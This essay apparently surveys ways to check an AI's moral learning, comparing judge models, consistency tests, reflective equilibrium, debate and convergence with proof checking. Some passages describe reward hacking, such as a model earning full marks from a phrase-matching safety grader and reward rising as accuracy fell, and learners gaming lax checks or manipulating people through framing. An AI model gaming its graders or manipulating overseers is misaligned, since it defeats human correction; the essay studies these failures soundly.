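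To score a moral answer, Wang and colleagues give the judge the question, the answer and criteria supplied with the dataset, and ask whether the answer meets the criteria. They use the probabilities the judge assigns to "yes" and "no". Log-odds of 1.0 mean that "yes" is about 2.7 times as likely as "no", or 73% against 27%. The judge is a frozen copy of Qwen-2.5-14B, the model they were training, so a score of +2.5 for a moral answer means that the model would probably have answered "yes" before training. The model still gets these points if the criteria are bad or the judge misinterprets the answer.

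Wang and colleagues know that the two rewards are not equally trustworthy, and they try to compensate. They present each problem in several forms, including some, such as multiple choice, whose answers a program can check. They call these forms anchors. During training, they push the model's average reward on the open-ended forms towards its reward on the anchors, which counteracts a suspiciously high open-ended reward.

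They then counted how often a model got every form of a problem right. The table gives results for problems unlike those in training.

| Model | Moral: single questions | Moral: every form | Maths: single questions | Maths: every form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 25% | 92% | 89% |
| Qwen with ordinary training | 63% | 15% | 82% | 41% |
| Qwen with anchors | 81% | 48% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-5.2 had not received this training. Under the stricter count, its mathematics score barely fell, but its moral score fell by two thirds. Anchors helped the smaller model a great deal in both subjects.

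A cruder method penalised any gap in accuracy between the forms, which a model can close by getting worse at multiple choice. The method harmed performance on moral problems much more than on mathematical ones. On familiar kinds of problem, the share the model got right in every form fell from 34% to 7% in morality and from 65% to 61% in mathematics. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to mathematics having reliable checks for most of its forms.

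They also tried replacing the judge for open-ended safety questions with a program that looked for phrases such as "I am sorry". With ordinary training, the model soon earned nearly full marks from the program but did badly with a stricter judge. When trained with anchors, it did well with both.

This is a real improvement, but "right" means something different in the two halves of the table. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the open-ended moral answers. The moral anchors came from scenarios that the dataset's makers considered unambiguous, so the answer key records what almost everyone already accepts. If a model identifies cheating as wrong in a multiple-choice test, the method can help it give the same answer when someone asks indirectly. But the method has no anchor for the case of the woman's promise.

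### The same question in other words

Researchers can look for mistakes without an answer key by asking the same question in two opposite ways. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to four chatbots and several hundred people. One dilemma, described in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, is about someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Anyone who says no both to leaving the call to help and to staying on it rather than helping has contradicted themselves.

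In dilemmas adapted from an internet forum, reversing the question shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points. It shifted the chatbots' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points, because they tended to say no regardless of the question. The chatbots also preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did.

The researchers traced these habits to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases. The version with only pretraining did not, and neither did one that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. The model had apparently learned the biases from people's approval of replies, though hardly any of those people would defend them.

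Small changes to a question's wording can change a model's moral judgement. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views do not stand. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found little effect from surface wording. Changing it altered 7.5% of verdicts, hardly more than repeating the identical question did. Telling the story from another person's point of view altered 24.3%. Some of those changes may be reasonable, since a reader can learn something from who is telling the story.

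If inconsistency is the problem, one could train a model to be consistent. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) did so in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, though this was not quite their aim. They hoped that a model that learned to argue well would also judge well. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that in each, a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small Google model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the winning arguments.

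The model's judgements of arguments matched people's fairly well. When its preference did not depend on the order of the arguments, it agreed with crowdworkers 78.5% of the time. Agreement was 93% when the crowd strongly preferred one argument and 55%, little better than chance, when the crowd was nearly split.

After training, swapping the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed the model's verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But the model still switched sides in a quarrel to agree with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, from 45.3%). Its accuracy at choosing a fable's moral from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also seems to have learned to sound sure, as it used "must" and "should" much more often, and the reward favoured those words above every other feature of style that the team measured.

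The model was small, and a larger one might have learned more from the same training. The result is still a useful warning about consistency tests. A contradiction proves that at least one of two answers is wrong, but a model can remove the contradiction by consistently giving a wrong answer.

### Good advice and shared reasons

People often like the moral advice that chatbots give. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Christian Terwiesch, Gideon Nave and Lennart Meincke compared GPT-4's advice on 20 dilemmas with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes "The Ethicist" column for The New York Times. Penn Today reports that experienced professionals, who did not know which advice was whose, could not tell which was more useful. Other participants preferred the chatbot's advice 59.6% of the time.

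That is impressive for a model from 2023. But readers can prefer advice because it is well written or agrees with them. The experiment could not separate these reasons from the advice being right, since nobody, including Appiah, had a list of correct answers to his letters.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, looked at the reasons behind verdicts. Three people judged each of 500 short cases, and the best three models matched the majority on 88% to 89% of them. This is about as often as the people agreed with one another. For some of the cases, people and models also ticked the principles behind their verdict, such as harm, respect or keeping promises. The team measured how far two lists overlapped:

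overlap = principles on both lists ÷ principles on either list

If one person ticks harm and promises, and another ticks harm and respect, the overlap is 1/3. On questions of everyday morality, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two leading models.

Machidon and colleagues conclude that models reach the same verdicts as people but for different reasons. The numbers support this only weakly, because people hardly shared one another's reasons either. The models are strikingly alike, so if three chatbots give the woman the same advice for the same reasons, she should not count them as three independent opinions.

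### Whose verdicts?

MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, was trained by a professional ethicist. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that the ethicist rated how strongly four duties applied to each possible response to a case and said which response was right. The program needed one definite verdict for every case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it could predict what its own trainer would say.

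Reward models can learn from people who disagree, but they learn only how many people took each side. Machidon and colleagues say they do not treat their majority labels as moral truth. The same caution applies to every score in these experiments, because each measures agreement with somebody's verdicts, preferences or written criteria, or agreement between a model's own answers.

Delphi could distinguish killing a bear to save a child from killing a bear to please a child. A machine that can do this has learned to use the word "wrong" much as its teachers do. Nobody had to show it wrongness itself, just as a child doesn't have to see the number seven to learn it. Where nearly everyone agrees, and there is no reason to think they are all mistaken, learning from people's judgements may be enough.

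Suppose someone had built Delphi in a slaveholding town in 1800, with labels from the townspeople and a rubric from the local clergy. It could have matched 92.8% of the labels it had not seen, met every criterion in the rubric and given the same verdicts however anyone worded the question. The townspeople would have marked it down for saying that slavery was wrong. Jiang and colleagues' test of human rights would have shown that the machine's acceptance of slavery was a fault, but only to someone who already believed in those rights.

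## What could check moral learning?

The slaveholding townspeople could not have caught the machine's mistake by comparing its verdicts with their own. They needed a check whose result did not depend on what they already believed. Proof assistants give mathematicians a check of this kind, and five properties make it useful to a learner:

1. A near-zero false-accept rate. Hardly any wrong proof gets through.
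2. Independence from the proposer. The result is the same whoever wrote the proof and whatever they wanted.
3. Low cost. A computer can check thousands of attempts.
4. Wide coverage. Mathematicians could in principle write out almost any of their proofs formally.
5. Resistance to search. A learner that will try anything to get accepted rarely succeeds without a real proof.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, gives factorisation as an example of independence. Even a superintelligence could not pass off two wrong factors on someone who multiplied them together. Carlsmith contrasts this with a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. She believes it partly because she doubts Bob could invent such a good story, so she would have much less reason to believe the same story from a cleverer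 suspect.

A check that works well on honest attempts may fail once a learner has practised against it, so resistance to search has to be considered separately. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma used programs as judges, so replacing human opinion with software is not enough to prevent this.

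### What a 5% error rate does

Suppose a learner proposes 100,000 answers to hard questions, 1% of which are right, and a check accepts 90% of the right ones. The table compares two false-accept rates.

| | 5% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4,950 | about 0.1 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | about 15% | over 99.9% |

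In general, if p is the share of proposals that are right, t the share of right answers the check accepts and f its false-accept rate, then

share of accepted answers that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

When right answers are rare, p is small, and f has to be much smaller still.

Repeated attempts make a lax check even less useful. If a learner submits 20 wrong answers to the 5% check, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A learner that discovers why a wrong answer passed can get wrong answers through more often, because it can use the same trick every time.

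These numbers are invented. Measuring the false-accept rate of a real check on moral answers would require a separate list of wrong answers, and no such list exists for disputed questions. But the calculation shows how well a check must perform to do for morality what a proof assistant does for mathematics.

### Deduction and consistency

Deduction from agreed principles comes closest to the check that mathematics has. A proof assistant can check any moral derivation as easily and strictly as it checked Gewirth's, but the principles that nearly everyone accepts do not settle what the woman should do about her promise. A learner can reach a verdict by adding premises, but if its trainers reward it for any valid derivation, it can add any premises at all. For example, it could add "Always do what is best for your neighbours" and derive in about two lines that she should stay.

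Trainers could fix the premises in advance, but the learner could still search for a convenient description of the case, as John Doe did when he limited his rule to people with his name. Carlsmith points out a similar gap in formal research on AI safety. Much of its value is supposed to come from expressing an intuitive idea mathematically, but no formal method can check that the mathematics has captured the idea. He thinks the clearest progress in philosophy consists of proofs, impossibility results and plainly valid arguments, but people still have to decide whether to accept the premises.

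Consistency tests cover more questions. They take little effort to run and work the same way no matter who trained the learner. A tester can change any detail that should not matter, not only the wording that caused chatbots to fail.

The tester must know which details don't matter, though. Suppose someone had tested the machine in the slaveholding town by swapping the races of the owner and the enslaved person. The machine would have changed its verdict, and anyone who thought race was irrelevant would have called this a contradiction. But most of the townspeople thought race mattered, so they would have seen two different cases, each judged correctly. The test would have exposed the mistake only to someone who already thought race was irrelevant.

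A learner can also be consistently wrong, so training it to pass may make its mistakes harder to notice.

### A machine in reflective equilibrium

In reflective equilibrium, when principles and verdicts conflict, either can be revised. Rettig (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, explains that the standard method also draws on background theories about the world. Rettig compares the result to an FBI report in which evidence and testimony fit together. In Norman Daniels's influential account, any type of judgement can be revised.

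A machine could work through the adjustments much faster than a person. Suppose it believes that breaking a promise is wrong, that leaving a sick neighbour alone is wrong, and that the woman can do something that isn't wrong. It can make these beliefs consistent by giving up any one of them. If it had ten unrelated conflicts like this, it could settle them in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways. To choose among them, it has to consider its confidence in each belief and how well each fits with the rest, but it got that confidence from its teachers.

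Background theories can partly tie the method to facts about the world. A townsman who defended slavery by claiming that enslaved people were content would have had to drop the claim once he looked at the evidence, and then find another defence or change his mind. Bias is harder to remove. *Intuitions, Biases, and Extra-Wide Reflective Equilibrium* develops a version of the method meant to check how far bias has influenced people's intuitions. This could show that a judgement is suspect, but the person would still need other judgements to replace it.

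In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith proposes letting AI systems reflect on their ethical views, and perhaps modify themselves, in a safely contained setting to see what happens. If researchers ran this many times from slightly different starting points, they would learn whether those differences grow large.

People would not learn whether the machine had reached the right moral views. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, is fairly optimistic about machines' prospects in philosophy but concedes that reflection might only make a learner's beliefs consistent without correcting its wrong starting points. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* adds that a machine should not be sure that its own equilibrium would match that of any human. If it rejected something that everyone believes, people would have only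 their own judgement to tell them whether it had made a discovery or a mistake.

### Debate before a judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that two AI models could debate a question in front of a human judge who could not have answered it alone. Each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may only need to examine the point on which they finally disagree.

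Suppose two models give different totals for 1,024 receipts, far more than the judge wants to add up. She asks each model for separate totals for the first and second halves. Each model's two figures must add up to its overall total, so the models' figures must differ for at least one half. She picks a half where they differ and asks both models to split it again. After ten rounds, they have different figures for a single receipt, which she can read.

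Now suppose the models disagree about whether the woman should stay with her neighbour. One says that the neighbour might collapse if left alone, and the other denies it, so the judge calls the neighbour's doctor. They also disagree about whether the friend has anyone else to help her move, and the judge settles that with another phone call. But they may still disagree about whether a small risk to the neighbour matters more than a firm promise to the friend. The judge can ask them how small the risk is and how much the friend is relying on the promise, but even if they agree on both, she still has to weigh one against the other, and there is nothing she can look up to settle that. A judge who grew up in the slaveholding town will probably decide the last moral claim in a debate about slavery the way the town taught her to.

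The halving trick also works only because a total is the sum of its parts. Nobody has shown that the verdict on an action depends so simply on the verdicts on its parts.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety and the methods of philosophy, contrasts mathematics with philosophy in general in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). In mathematics, a proof can settle any debate, with perhaps a couple more rounds of debate to find and repair flaws. He compares this to NP, the class of computational problems whose solutions are quick to check once found. In philosophy, he thinks there may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle every question.

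A debate could still remove many bad arguments, and researchers can measure how many. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing whether people who miss them do better with help from AI. If they still accept 5 of 100 faulty arguments, their false-accept rate for this kind of mistake is 5%. It is a good experiment, but it measures only mistakes that people know how to plant, and nobody in the town would have planted "slavery is permissible" as an error.

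Carlsmith also doubts that breaking up a task always helps. He finds it hard to believe that a large team of ordinary crowdworkers could judge new research in string theory, even if they divided the work and listened to AI models debate it. A judge of moral questions at least understands what the models are discussing, but it may be easier to persuade her than to inform her. Dai worries that developers will optimise AI systems for persuasion, leaving people with no defence against philosophical arguments that are bad but convincing.

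### When different inquirers agree

Agreement among several judges may be better evidence than the verdict of one unreliable judge. Suppose three judges each accept 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. All three will accept the same wrong answer one time in 8,000. Of the 100,000 proposals, they will unanimously accept about 729 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so more than 98% of the answers they all accept will be right.

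This is a large improvement, but it requires the judges to make their mistakes independently. If they learned from the same teachers and make the same mistakes, three judges are hardly better than one. Machidon and colleagues' results suggest that leading AI models may be alike in this way. Even if everyone in the slaveholding town had accepted slavery, counting more of them would not have made their agreement better evidence that it was right.

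Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different AI models to do philosophy and trusting them on the subjects where they converge. Their agreement would be informative only if they started from views that really differ, for example if one were trained on Kantian philosophers and another on utilitarian ones. If both then concluded that the woman should stay, neither could have just copied the other's theory. But they might still share an assumption that neither group of philosophers had questioned.

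A commenter on Dai's post similarly proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking whether they kept agreeing with one another and with people given good conditions for thinking. Dai replied that this could easily miss errors nobody knew to test for, including whole classes of problems nobody had yet thought of.

Moral divergence is also hard to interpret. When two groups of topologists claimed to have proved contradictory results, everyone knew that one group had made a mistake. But Bentham's Bulldog allows that the ideal Kantian philosopher might be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian. If so, the two could go on disagreeing without either having made a mistake that a third person could identify.

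### Checking the thinker

People often trust an answer because they trust whoever gave it. Carlsmith describes evaluating a string theory textbook either by reading it and trying to follow its claims or by looking into the professors who wrote it and the reviewers who approved it. Looking into the authors makes the check depend on the proposer, but it may be the only option for a reader who cannot follow the claims.

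Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan of this kind devised by Carl Shulman, who has written widely on the future of AI. Developers would train several AI systems to reason in different ways. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories. The developers would find out which system did best on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, physics and forecasting, and then ask that system about morality.

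The plan is attractive because the checkable questions would have a low false-accept rate. But the best method for predicting the weather may not be the best one for judging promises. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a good moral reasoner might also need the right initial intuitions, which no forecasting test would reveal. The near-zero correlation between moral and mathematical scores in *MoReBench* slightly supports this worry.

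Another of Bentham's Bulldog's proposals assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Most philosophers could not have written Derek Parfit's books, but they can tell that the books are very good. Philosophers would therefore grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, without marking them down for their conclusions. The best of these systems would grade the next generation, and so on. This might produce very skilful reasoners. But if the graders ignore conclusions, two skilful reasoners can both get top marks for giving the woman opposite advice, as happened with the expert arguments in *MoReBench*. If the graders consider conclusions, each generation may pass its prejudices on to the next.

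Researchers could also examine the inner workings of an AI system. Carlsmith writes that if they could tell what the system was trying to do, they would have strong evidence of whether it was trying its hardest, even when they couldn't evaluate its answers. This would help catch a system that lies. But a sincere defender of slavery would pass this check, because he was trying to get the answer right.

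### What people would endorse in the end

Some philosophers hold that the right moral answer is whatever people would endorse after ideal reflection, with all the relevant facts, no bias and unlimited time. A moral realist might say that ideal reflection leads people to the truth without creating it. On either view, the townspeople's verdict on slavery might fail the standard of ideal reflection even if they all agreed.

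Bentham's Bulldog argues that if moral truths are facts about our attitudes, they should be easier for AI to discover, because what we would care about in imagined circumstances is verifiable. But it is verifiable only if somebody can arrange those circumstances. Researchers could ask a model to predict what 100 people will think about the promise after a weekend of discussion, then hold the discussion and compare. They cannot hold a discussion that lasts a thousand years and is free of bias. They also need to decide which shorter discussions come closest to that ideal, since a weekend of talking to their neighbours might have made the townspeople surer that slavery was right.

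Another problem is knowing when to stop. Someone searching for a formal proof may never find one, but if she does, she knows she has finished. Dai compares philosophy to a kind of computer, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can change answers it has already given. It counts as solving a problem if it eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody watching can tell whether its current answer is final.

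Different people might also settle on different answers, and someone would then have to decide whose reflection counts. Carlsmith considers whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. He thinks there may be no single correct way to extend our present moral practices to this question, and that people could differ in how they would reflect as well as in their starting values.

The table compares proof checking with the main candidates.

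| Check | Near-zero false-accept rate? | Independent of the proposer? | Cheap? | Wide coverage? | Resists search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes, given the axioms | Yes | Yes, once someone has written the proof | Yes, within mathematics | Yes, apart from rare software bugs |
| Deduction from agreed principles | Yes, given the principles | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the learner can't choose the premises |
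| Consistency across cases | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because a learner can be consistently wrong |
| Reflective equilibrium by machine | Nobody knows | No, if the learner does the reflecting | Fairly | Yes | Probably not |
| Debate | Depends on the judge | Partly, since an opponent looks for mistakes | Fairly | Yes | Depends on the judge |
| Convergence | Only if mistakes are independent | Only if the inquirers are | No | Only where they agree | Less well if they share weaknesses |
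| Ideal reflection | Perhaps, by definition | Yes | Nobody can run it | Yes | Nobody can run it |

### How far could rejection take a learner?

Several of these checks can show that something is wrong with a set of moral beliefs. But of the checks anyone can run, only deduction can establish that a disputed answer is right, and only if its premises are right. A contradiction rules out only a combination of beliefs, so the learner can keep any one of them by giving up another. If a check could reliably reject a single answer, such as "she should stay", the learner would know that it is not the case that she should stay, and the lack of a check that confirms answers would not matter.

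Rejecting combinations can be enough to single out one answer. The rules of sudoku only forbid a digit from appearing twice in the same row, column or box. When enough digits are filled in at the start, only one grid fits the rules, and a solver who has found it can be certain of every square. But if a puzzle has fewer than 17 starting digits, it has either no solution or more than one, and checking the solutions against the rules can't show which one the setter had in mind.

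The moral judgements that nearly everyone shares are like the starting digits. Together with consistency, they rule out many moral codes, including any that permits burning babies for fun. But they do not seem to rule out either the code that puts promises first or the one that puts the sick first. More starting digits would help, and people may come to agree on more cases, but agreement helps in this way only if what people agree on is true.

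A wrong starting digit sometimes clashes with the others. The solver then reaches a dead end and knows that at least one of the digits is wrong, though not which. Similarly, a townsman who believed that all people have a right to liberty, and that enslaved people are people, could not consistently believe that slavery violates nobody's rights. Many people must have changed their minds about slavery after noticing a conflict like this. Others removed the contradiction by denying that enslaved people had the same rights.

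Rejection may therefore improve a learner's moral beliefs a good deal, provided the learner starts with enough true ones. The learner also needs a reason to give definite answers, because the safest way to avoid contradiction is to answer every question with "it depends". Similarly, the models that Bottman and Oblomkov trained could get an easy reward by giving the answer that nobody tested. A trainer can penalise vagueness, but a learner forced to choose between staying and going will then choose for reasons that the check does not examine.

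### Slow checks and old mathematics

Dai thinks these difficulties reflect how little anyone understands about philosophy. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), he compares them to the trouble image generators then had with hands, which often had four or six fingers. Developers could expect to fix this, because anyone can recognise a bad hand, people understand how hands work, and a camera can supply as many more examples as needed. None of this is true of philosophy. Generated hands have since improved a great deal, as Dai noted.

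He thinks philosophy may be a way of tackling any problem for which people have no established method, and that it works extremely slowly. People once used it to study nature and numbers and later developed science and mathematics as faster ways to answer those questions. He would like people to understand philosophical reasoning at least as well as they now understand mathematical reasoning. Without that understanding, he sees no good way to tell whether a machine trained to imitate philosophers will eventually reach the conclusions they would.

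Carlsmith agrees that philosophy is hard to evaluate. He counts it as conceptual research, meaning work that people cannot check by experiment or formal methods and can only think and argue about. Forecasting is also conceptual in this sense until events show who was right. In his later essay, he observes that ethics never gets this kind of feedback. People can find out what others have come to agree on, but he does not think such agreement feels much like ground truth.

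Carlsmith is more hopeful than Dai about what to do next. He would first automate the research that people can check by experiment, including studies of debate and of how AI systems behave when questions get harder. He would then use the results to evaluate conceptual work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a plan that begins similarly. The experiments could show which methods catch mistakes in subjects with known answers. To apply the results to ethics, people would have to assume that the same methods catch moral mistakes.

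The history of mathematics may suggest that Dai asks for too much. People did mathematics for thousands of years without proof assistants, and for most of that time without formal logic. Carlsmith notes that human readers have done "decently well" at telling whether mathematics is correct. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), the philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as a non-natural science, like mathematics. If he is right, philosophers may be able to rely on careful readers as mathematicians did.

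The arithmetic of false accepts gives this reply some support. Suppose that 80% of the proofs mathematicians submit are right, and that readers accept 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Then nearly 99% of accepted proofs will be right, even though the readers accept wrong proofs at the same rate as the check that left only 15% right. The figure is so high because careful authors got most of the proofs right before anyone checked them. A machine that already gives good answers to ordinary moral questions might likewise need only light correction.

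But old mathematics had other advantages. Doubters could ask for smaller steps, and anyone could test a general claim on particular numbers. Mathematicians were also mostly trying to prove their theorems, not just to get arguments past their readers. Carlsmith points out that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research, but that such evidence may be harder to get about an AI system. A guess of 80% is no longer safe if a learner produces thousands of arguments and keeps the ones that please its readers.

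A commenter on Dai's 2024 post thought the problem was less pressing because people would notice if an AI system were bad at philosophy and would not hand it important decisions. Dai was not reassured. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he argues that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and fears that people could use new technology to make their present values permanent before anyone finds the mistakes in them.

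Carlsmith thinks people can leave most of these questions for later, since nobody needs a theory of ethics to reject a machine that lies about its motives or kills everybody. He makes an exception for manipulation. A very capable AI system will often be able to predict how people will respond to each way of presenting a question. If they would approve of its plan under one description and object to it under another, the system cannot find out whether it is manipulating them just by asking, because it has to choose a description first.
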